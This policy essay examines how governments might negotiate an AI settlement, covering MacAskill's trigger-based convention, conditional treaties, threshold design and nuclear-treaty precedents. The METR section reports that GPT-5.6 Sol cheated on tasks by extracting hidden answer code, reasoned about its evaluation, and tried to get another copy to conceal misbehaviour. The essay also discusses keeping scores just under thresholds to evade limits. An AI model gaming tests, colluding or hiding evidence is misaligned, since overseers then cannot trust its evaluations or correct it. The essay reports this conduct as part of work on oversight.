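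The earlier worked example shows how much uncertainty they need. The final settlement divides 80 units. Without an agreement, the leading country gets 65 and the other gets 10, with 5 wasted. Now suppose the two countries bargain before they know which will lead. A country that thinks it has a probability p of leading expects to get

65p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 55p

If both countries think their chances are 50 per cent, each expects 37.5, so an equal split of 40 each is better for both. If they agree that one country has a 70 per cent chance, it expects 48.5 and the other expects 26.5. Together that is 75 of the 80 units, so they can still find a deal, but the likely leader will reject an equal split and want at least 48.5. At 90 per cent it will want almost 60, nearly as much as it could take by waiting.

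The two countries must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of leading, each expects 43 units, and together they want 86 when only 80 exist. With these numbers, a deal becomes impossible once both put their own chances above about 55 per cent. Fear of losing makes a deal easier, because a cautious country will accept less than it expects on average to avoid ending up with 10.

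The two leading powers' behaviour in 2026 suggests that they already have a fair idea of their positions. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, and said that it opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Xi Jinping had argued in July that AI should not be a solo performance by one country and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. Each leader took the stance that suits his country now. Asia Times quotes a critic of the United States who believes that Washington wants early global rules to lock other countries into permanent disadvantage.

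China may still think it can win. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks this makes cooperation harder. This would correspond to the case in the worked example where both countries overestimate their own chances.

The UN Charter is a discouraging precedent for negotiating final terms in advance. The main powers that drafted it knew by 1944 that they were likely to win the war, and they gave themselves permanent seats on the Security Council. France got one largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the others had to persuade the French to accept it. France still has its veto more than eighty years later.

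Uncertainty is probably greater within countries than between them. A US senator can't know which party will control the government when a takeoff comes, so both parties have reason to limit what a president could do with an AI-run army. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such limits to become harder to agree on as it gets clearer who will benefit. The uncertainty argument therefore supports early limits on the abuse of power more than early agreement on each country's share.

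### What early drafters cannot know

The delegates signed the UN Charter three weeks before the first atomic bomb test on 16 July 1945. Truman had learned about the bomb in April, but most delegates did not know it existed. The world security system they set up had no provisions on nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union had blocked by the end of the year. Negotiators today know that AI is coming, but they could still write detailed rules for data centres and miss a development as important as the bomb.

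Waiting might not have helped the delegates who wrote the UN Charter in 1945. A year later they would have known about the atomic bomb, but the United States and the Soviet Union would have trusted each other less and might not have agreed on a charter at all. Terms negotiated early have gaps, but if the parties wait until they know more, they may no longer have reasons to agree.

Economists call an agreement that doesn't cover every situation an incomplete contract. In work from the 1980s and 1990s, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open about its use. If a factory and its supplier didn't foresee a design change, for example, the owner of the machines can decide how to use them, which strengthens the owner's position in any new bargain. In an AI settlement, the party that controls the models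 and data centres would have a similar advantage. A fast takeoff would produce more situations that the drafters hadn't foreseen, and so leave more decisions to that party.

Amendments could fill the gaps, but they can be hard to pass, as the UN Charter shows. Amending it takes the support of two-thirds of the General Assembly, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The 1945 journal article warned that it was dangerous to bar change in a constitutional document. Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, defended the great powers' special position and said that the Charter gave "full opportunity for later amendments". The UN has amended the Charter only five times, between 1965 and 1973, to make room for new members after decolonisation. A review conference planned for 1955 never met.

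Members have also changed how the Charter works without amending it. They treat a permanent member's abstention as agreement, although the text requires a concurring vote, and they let Russia take over the Soviet seat in 1991. Such informal changes can help an early agreement survive, but only if enough of the powerful members accept them.

Early drafters would also lack the advanced AI advice that Forethought hopes will improve the second stage. This matters a great deal if one party can block every revision, but less if later negotiators can use the advice to revise the text.

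### Fixing some terms and leaving others open

A middle course is to agree in advance on some principles, some default terms and a procedure for writing the rest. South Africa's negotiators did much of this with their 34 principles and their rules for resolving a deadlock.

Negotiators should settle early the terms that are likely to be fairer if nobody yet knows who will lead, such as a ban on using AI to threaten another member's government or a minimum share of newly valuable resources. They can postpone terms that depend on technical knowledge, such as how to inspect a data centre or which AI capabilities need special controls. Voting shares are harder because they divide power but also depend on future populations, which nobody can predict. The parties could guarantee each founder a minimum share and leave the rest of the formula for later.

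A principle saves time only if it is specific enough to rule something out. Nepal's parties promised a federal state in 2007 and spent the next eight years arguing about provinces. South Africa's principle that the provinces must not lose substantial powers was still vague, but the judges could check the final text against it.

Default terms apply if the parties fail to agree on anything better, and they matter most to the weaker side. Without them, a leader can stall and keep whatever it already controls. In the worked example, a default that gave the follower 35 of the 80 units would remove the leader's reason to stall. But the default must take effect without the leader's consent, or it would be another promise. It must also be good enough to keep, because whoever benefits from it will have little reason to accept a replacement.

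The UN Charter left open one essential matter, the supply of armed forces to the Security Council, and set no default. Members were to negotiate agreements later to provide the forces, but no country ever concluded one. The Military Staff Committee, which was to direct the forces, had effectively stopped functioning by 1948. The great powers' permanent seats and vetoes took effect immediately because they needed no further agreement. Weaker parties to an AI settlement should be wary of a text that gives the leader its powers at once and leaves the limits on those powers for later.

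Negotiating procedures requires the least knowledge of future technology. Negotiators could decide now who would draft the final terms, how long the drafters would have, what majority they would need and who would settle disputes. MacAskill's draft treaty lacks most of these rules, and negotiators could add them without predicting what superintelligence will be like.

### Where governments could negotiate now

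The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but these stalled. That year Xi and President Joe Biden also agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. At a summit in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. The two sides discussed AI again in September during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive.

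Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later formally established the dialogue. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text, which ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside the Chinese one, is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November". Neither text mentions negotiating a settlement.

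The two governments have made some progress since then. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent announced after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

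The military understanding is very incomplete. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not said how they would monitor compliance, and still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Until they decide, each army can interpret the understanding as it likes.

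The incident channel is also unfinished. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not reveal who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November or the summit took its place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

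Military talks between the two countries have moved slowly even on narrower questions. In September the countries promised to finish a crisis-prevention memorandum as soon as possible. They held working-group meetings in November, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that progress had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

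In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend limiting the dialogue to an exchange of technical best practices, without formal negotiation, and keeping export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Such a dialogue could not produce final terms, because those two issues are among the main things a settlement would have to divide. It may still be the best approach for reducing accidents, and McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

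Negotiating in advance could still lay useful groundwork. In July, Triolo expected the US-China talks to begin with basic questions such as how to define a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Any later treaty would need such definitions, and governments would need staff who could draft it, as Pasvolsky's group did from 1942. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the technical ability to evaluate AI models and authority over national security.

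Other countries have broader forums with less power. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to all member states but covers only non-military AI. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 have produced voluntary declarations. MacAskill's nine founders have no forum of their own, although five of them already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. They could draft a text among themselves first, as the four powers did at Dumbarton Oaks, but the countries that joined later would again have little say over the main terms.

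## How would an agreement that starts at a trigger work?

Governments know too little about AI to negotiate final terms today, but they may lose their power to bargain if they wait. A trigger might help with both problems. It is a condition, defined in advance, that brings an agreement into effect when it is met. The parties decide now when they will act and what they will do first, and they negotiate most of the terms once the condition is met.

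### MacAskill's convention

William MacAskill proposes such an agreement in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (Forethought, January 2026), a sketch from a line of research he does not currently plan to continue. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of this and related notes, Forethought calls the plan potentially feasible if governments can reach agreements quickly enough, but finds it unclear whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

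The plan begins with a threshold that marks the start of the intelligence explosion. The plan's designers would choose benchmarks in advance, which could include technical tests of AI, investment in AI and economic statistics. The benchmarks would only guide a panel of leading experts, who would decide whether AI had crossed the threshold.

The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month once the trigger occurred, and to host a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights. MacAskill thinks China and some European countries matter most. The delegates could give their views, but he expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, because a more equal arrangement would be much less feasible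 politically.

The delegates would draft a series of treaties on questions that current law barely covers. Some would deal with AI itself, including limits on further development, spending on safety, and whether many actors or only a few may have superintelligence. Others would cover new weapons, rights to solar power in space, the protection of democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill wants a single convention because these issues would reach politicians at about the same time and a treaty on one could undermine a treaty on another. The convention could also take up problems nobody has thought of yet.

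This is a lot of work for one month. The San Francisco conference took two months to finish a single charter, after more than three years of American preparation. MacAskill expects a planned convention to encourage similar preparation, since think tanks would know that governments would need their drafts. The delegates could also extend the pause or postpone particular decisions, for example by restricting claims on resources in space. Without finished drafts, they could probably agree only on interim limits and a procedure for replacing them, so the parties would still need a second stage.

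### When the threshold should fall

MacAskill wants the convention to begin before AI poses a serious risk of takeover or another catastrophe, and before one country becomes so much more powerful than the others that they can no longer make credible threats. But he also wants it late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion may be very near, and that AI can help the delegates deliberate. He thinks an extra month is worth most at about this point. Declaring a starting date would also turn a gradual acceleration into a single event, which he thinks would make it easier for politicians to act and for civil society to organise.

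There may be no moment that satisfies all these conditions. AI that is good enough to advise on treaties may also be good enough to give the leading country a large advantage in cyberattack or military research. In that case, a panel that waited for good advice would convene the delegates after some had lost their leverage. If the conditions conflict, it seems better to meet early, since people have written every constitution so far with little or no help from AI.

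Governments would also have to start preparing soon. If Lifland and his colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, governments have at most about a year to choose the benchmarks, appoint the panel and secure the American promise.

### Objections to the convention

The leading country may have little reason to pause if it can get all the power by continuing. MacAskill replies that pausing would make other countries less likely to steal its model weights, cut off its supplies or attack first. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an intelligence explosion because it might undermine their position at the top of their own countries. Researchers could add pressure by forming what he calls a "Union of Concerned Computer Scientists", whose members would stop machine-learning research after the threshold if the United States broke its promise.

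The leader can pause for a month and stay ahead only if its lead is longer than a month, as MacAskill expects. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If so, a one-month pause would shrink the American lead by about a seventh if China kept going, and would not shrink it if China paused too. China could also use the month to try to steal model weights, but MacAskill thinks it would gain more by joining the convention.

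A harder objection to answer is that the United States might soon be too powerful for anyone to enforce the treaties against it. MacAskill replies that it might follow them anyway, and that the delegates could add guarantees, such as requiring further AI development to take place in an international project. But they would have to set up that project, with its kill switches and divided model weights, in about a month. As in the earlier worked example, weaker countries would discount the leader's promises unless the safeguards were already working.

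MacAskill concedes that the plan helps only in medium-speed takeoffs. If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, it could be well advanced before the delegates met, and if it were very slow, ordinary politics would be enough. He thinks the fastest case is very unlikely, and his best guess is that a takeoff would take months or a few years. If the convention opened two months after the threshold was crossed, a six-month takeoff would be a third over by then, and a two-year takeoff would be a twelfth over.

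He suggests that if governments could agree in advance, the pause could start as soon as AI crossed the threshold. That would deal with the delay, but in this example a one-month pause would end before the delegates arrived. The month would have to be counted from the opening of the convention, so governments would be promising to pause for more than a month in total.

The alternative he finds most compelling is to write at least minimal rules on all these issues now, but he prefers the convention because its delegates would know more and have better AI help. Governments could do both, with the early rules as the default if the convention failed.

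### Earlier if-then commitments and the conditional treaty

The idea of a conditional promise predates MacAskill's note. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended "if-then commitments" in the journal *Science*, which take effect if AI systems turn out to have specified dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies have since published frameworks that set capability thresholds and the response to each, such as pausing deployment or tightening security. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most of these thresholds are still defined qualitatively, which leaves each company room to interpret its own.

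In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, extended the idea to governments in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models in several countries, would set that threshold. A developer could continue training if it showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure the nonprofit takes from nuclear safety. Evaluators cannot yet measure such a risk nearly that precisely.

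Because the restrictions would not affect current AI, a government that thinks AGI is far away could sign the treaty without giving up much. One reader replied that this approach amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. A signature is also less informative when a government gives up little by signing. A commenter on MacAskill's note similarly said that some countries might promise larger concessions because they expect never to have to deliver them.

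Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set out the treaty in more detail in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be audited, along with its developer's security and management. The institutes would test the model at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to ensure that development paused. The rules would cover military as well as civilian models and, unlike some other proposals, would not exempt an international research institute. MacAskill's multinational AGI project would therefore have to pass the same audits as a private company.

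This treaty is only a safety brake, since it has no convention and does not address who should hold power after the pause. It would complement MacAskill's plan because governments could carry out a one-month pause much more easily if they already had auditors and a working procedure for stopping development.

Other proposals have no trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to strict limits on frontier AI. Governments can start today, before they have the political will for the full agreement. The US-China dialogue could be a first step, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue has no enforcement or verification mechanisms. Without a trigger or a deadline,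 nothing obliges the two governments to go further.

### Starting with limits and relaxing them

Finke considers the opposite design, in which the limits apply from the start and the conditions determine when to relax them. His example is a two-stage settlement. The NATO countries and China first cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. A new organisation then has five years to propose the conditions under which development could safely go further, and the parties must agree to them. He modelled it on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they agreed on specific measures, but Finke's limits would bind the parties during the research.

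| Proposal | Condition | Who judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | The intelligence explosion is beginning | A panel of experts | A one-month US pause and an international convention |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A model poses an unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes | Governments pause its development |
| Finke's agreement | AI development can safely go further | A new organisation, using conditions the parties accept | The limit on computing power rises |

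If MacAskill's panel cannot tell whether an intelligence explosion has begun, development continues, whereas Finke's organisation keeps the limit in place until it can tell that development is safe. Some people in the industry now accept something closer to Finke's rule. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September 2026 that further scaling should depend on whether developers can show that their systems remain safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026).

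Finke's design has a weakness at its deadline. If the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country that wanted to race could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Tying a whole treaty to such a condition also has little precedent. Finke looked at arms-control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set rules for a country that wants to leave.

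### Who would notice

Companies use new AI systems internally before they release them, so an intelligence explosion could be well under way before outsiders saw it. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify what companies must report. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Governments could also have outside auditors test systems before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does with its resident inspectors.

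Governments would also have to trust each other's testers. Scholefield and colleagues note that the most sensitive tests need security clearance, so an institute may only be able to run them on models from its own jurisdiction. The American institute would then decide whether American models had crossed the threshold, although its government might benefit from declaring this late. Weaker countries would prefer an early declaration, while their threats still work. China has no single official institute, but researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do the same work.

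Companies could try to influence the result too. Finke warns that developers will work to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, whether or not this makes AI safer, and that someone who wants to keep the limits could deliberately cause AI incidents. If meeting a condition would instead trigger the limits, a developer has an incentive to avoid meeting it, and could keep its models' scores on the chosen tests just below the threshold.

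METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much outside testers depend on the company. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

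### What to measure

Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use computing power as the threshold, because it is easy to count and a few companies supply most of the chips. But the proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations per training run, a factor of 10,000, and better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed limit. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained at the limit two years from now would match one that needs nine times as much computing power today. In a software-driven takeoff, a company could make most of its progress without exceeding the limit.

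Tests of a model's capabilities measure danger more directly but are harder to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, but a fast takeoff might not leave time for such a trial.

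### False alarms and missed alarms

The panel can make two kinds of mistake. It can declare an intelligence explosion that does not happen, or fail to declare one that does. A lower threshold leads to more false alarms and fewer missed ones, so the best threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the probability that an explosion has begun, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. The panel should declare when

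p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing an explosion would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should act once it sees a 10 per cent chance. Nine out of ten declarations made at exactly that point would turn out to be false.

A one-month pause does less harm than missing an intelligence explosion, which favours a low threshold. But each false alarm makes governments less likely to believe the next one, so F rises with each false alarm. The same commenter on MacAskill's note worried that a benchmark might trigger a declaration when AI progress was clearly not exploding, or that everyone might wait for an explosion that never came while the dangers of gradual progress built up. MacAskill does not say whether the United States would have to pause again after a false alarm.

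These mistakes would do less harm if the agreement had several thresholds. At the lowest, companies would open their records to the panel and governments would start drafting. Development would stop only at the highest. The panel could then act on weak evidence without losing credibility, and the delegates would have drafts to work from if the pause came.

### METR's time horizon in 2026

The best-known measure of AI's ability to work independently is METR's time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It is a single number that usually rises steadily, so it looks like a natural trigger.

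METR's measurements were already imprecise when time horizons were shorter. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By June, the larger set was no longer enough to measure GPT-5.6 Sol.

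That model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways, each treating these attempts differently.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
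| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The middle estimate leaves out the cheating, which removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed a 24-hour trigger under two of the three methods, but a 100-hour trigger under only one. The governments would have had to agree on how to score cheating before they knew which method favored them.

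METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used other test results, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. This supports MacAskill's choice to let experts decide, with benchmarks only as guidelines. But an intelligence explosion would break the trend, so a panel that relied on the trend would be most likely to go wrong when its decision mattered most.

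A reassuring test result may also be misleading. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation itself, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that this behaviour was easy to see. It might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

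### The cost of a late start

Even if the measure is accurate, responding to it takes time. Testers have to run and check the evaluation, the panel has to meet, and governments have to act. AI keeps improving in the meantime. If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a lag of t months. With a doubling time of four months, close to the recent pace, it grows about 1.7 times during a three-month lag. Governments that meant to act at a time horizon of 40 hours would act at about 67 hours.

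The table shows how this changes if progress speeds up. The last column assumes ten times the four-month pace.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | About 180 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | About 33,000 times |

These figures are task lengths, and military or economic power might grow much more slowly. METR's tasks could not measure most of the figures in the last column.

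Governments can allow for a known lag by lowering the threshold. To act at 40 hours after a three-month lag, they would set the trigger at about 24 hours if the doubling time were four months. At ten times that pace, they would have to set it at 13 minutes, which AI passed long ago, so no threshold chosen today could make up for a three-month lag. Governments would have to either begin the pause on the day of the panel's declaration or slow development before the threshold.

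## Do parties honour commitments made in advance?

A trigger agreement works only if the parties keep their promises once the trigger occurs. Two nuclear agreements show how much this can depend on drafting. A clause in the 2015 deal with Iran restored United Nations sanctions within 30 days in 2025, although Iran, Russia and China objected. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not come into force. AI companies have also made conditional promises, and several came under strain in 2026.

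### The Iran snapback

Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Normally the Council could restore them only by passing a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto. To avoid this, the drafters arranged for the Council to vote instead on whether to keep the sanctions lifted.

*Iran* (2025), by the research group Security Council Report, describes the procedure, known as "snapback". A participant that believed Iran was in "significant non-performance" could refer the dispute to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council, which then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the resolution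 did not pass in time, the old sanctions returned automatically.

To keep the sanctions relief, Iran's supporters therefore needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France. Russia and China's own vetoes could not help, because there was no resolution restoring sanctions that they could block.

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. The required resolution, drafted by South Korea as Council president, got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, on 19 September. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also won only four votes, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). The UN Secretariat reapplied the sanctions on 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

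Iran, Russia and China called the notification void in letters summarised in a report by the Secretary-General (UN, 2025). Iran argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the clause by breaking their own commitments, and Russia argued that they had never properly activated the dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had activated it in January 2020. Nobody had to rule on these arguments before the deadline passed. The Council's resolution, as quoted in The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, required only that a participant "believes" there has been significant non-performance, so the accusers also decided whether the condition had been met.

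The snapback clause for UN sanctions on Iran depended on others accepting the notification that triggered it. The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, but most other Security Council members dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. In 2025 the UN Secretariat treated a new notification as valid and told member states that the sanctions applied again. An automatic agreement needs a clear rule about who may trigger it and officials who will carry it out.

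Deciding to begin took the longest. Iran stopped implementing its nuclear commitments in February 2021, according to the international inspectors cited in the UN report, and the Europeans waited another four and a half years to act. By then, they said, Iran had more than 40 times the agreed amount of enriched uranium. They may have acted then because the Council's resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025 and Russia would take over the presidency that month. If governments can choose whether to use a trigger, it may need an expiry date like this to make them decide.

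### What happened to the monitors

The restored sanctions came with a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to report violations. Both needed further decisions from the Council, which Russia and China were able to block. A year later the committee had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The Secretary-General had proposed members for the panel, but the Council never approved them.

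On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The British foreign ministry said in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* that the panel would stop operating but the sanctions still bound every country. The United States now wants an independent panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

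This is close to a controlled comparison, since the same countries fought over the same sanctions in the same Council. Russia and China lost when inaction by the Council would bring the sanctions back, and won when inaction would end the monitors' work.

The sanctions have had limited effect since. Russia and China say the sanctions are not in force. The United States says Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, but the Council has no panel of independent experts to check this. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025.

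The main promises of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal did not last. The United States left in May 2018, less than three years after agreeing to it, and Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits on its nuclear programme. The snapback provision could restore UN sanctions on Iran, but the deal had no comparable penalty for the United States.

### The test-ban treaty

The test-ban treaty will enter into force 180 days after all 44 listed countries have ratified it. These countries had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them when the treaty was written. The rule presumably reassured each of them that it would not have to give up testing while a rival remained free to continue. According to *Article XIV*, the Federation of American Scientists' explanation of the clause, the treaty could have come into force as early as 24 September 1998.

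Thirty years after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, 35 of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on the same footing as the United States. In all, 179 countries have ratified, but the treaty cannot take effect without the missing nine.

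Unanimity becomes harder to achieve as the number of required countries grows. If each of 44 countries had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be only 10 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it would be 64 per cent. For the nine founders in MacAskill's draft treaty, a 95 per cent chance each would give 63 per cent. Countries' decisions are not independent in practice, and Russia's withdrawal shows that one country's refusal can lead another to withdraw its support.

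Any one participant could trigger the snapback clause. Even if Britain, France and Germany had each been only 50 per cent likely to do so, independently of the others, there would have been an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one would.

Yet countries have mostly done what the test-ban treaty asks. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty's monitoring network is more than 90 per cent complete. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that Russia hosts 32 of the network's 337 sites and still sends their data to Vienna.

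The nuclear powers seem to have refrained from testing because each saw little to gain from it while the others also refrained, and because a test is hard to hide. That kind of restraint can end quickly. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that Russia would respond in proportion if anyone else tested, and that it was too optimistic to rule out a resumption. An AI pause without legal force might hold for a while under the same conditions, but only if each side could detect cheating, which is harder with algorithms than with explosions.

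Even if the test ban treaty came into force, a country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests" (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2026). Any government could claim that an intelligence explosion met this condition. If an AI treaty copied the clause, parties could lawfully leave just when the treaty was supposed to bind them, though a fast takeoff might be over before the six months were up.

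### Who must act, and what happens if nobody does

Commitments can also fail by expiring without a replacement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, which left those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

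| Decision | Who must act | If nobody acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the Iran snapback | Any one participant | Sanctions relief continues | Three countries acted after years of delay |
| Stop the snapback once it has started | Nine Council members, with no veto | Sanctions return | Sanctions returned on schedule |
| Renew the panel on Iran sanctions | Nine Council members, with no veto | The panel ends | Russia and China vetoed the renewal |
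| Bring the test-ban treaty into force | All 44 listed countries | The treaty stays out of force | Nine ratifications are missing |
| Replace New START | The United States and Russia | Limits end | They agreed on no replacement |

MacAskill's convention would begin with a pause by the United States, and AI development would continue if the United States did nothing. In this respect, the convention resembles the last three cases more than snapback. His draft treaty has no fallback if its deadline passes, so it could end as New START did.

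A version modelled on snapback would make the leader's permissions temporary. For example, two-thirds of the founders might have to vote every six months to let the project continue training larger models. A founder that wanted to stop would then only have to withhold its consent, and the leader would have to persuade the others. Much would depend on who could enforce a pause. Other governments imposed the sanctions on Iran without needing its help, whereas the leader would have to stop its own computers unless the other founders could switch them off.

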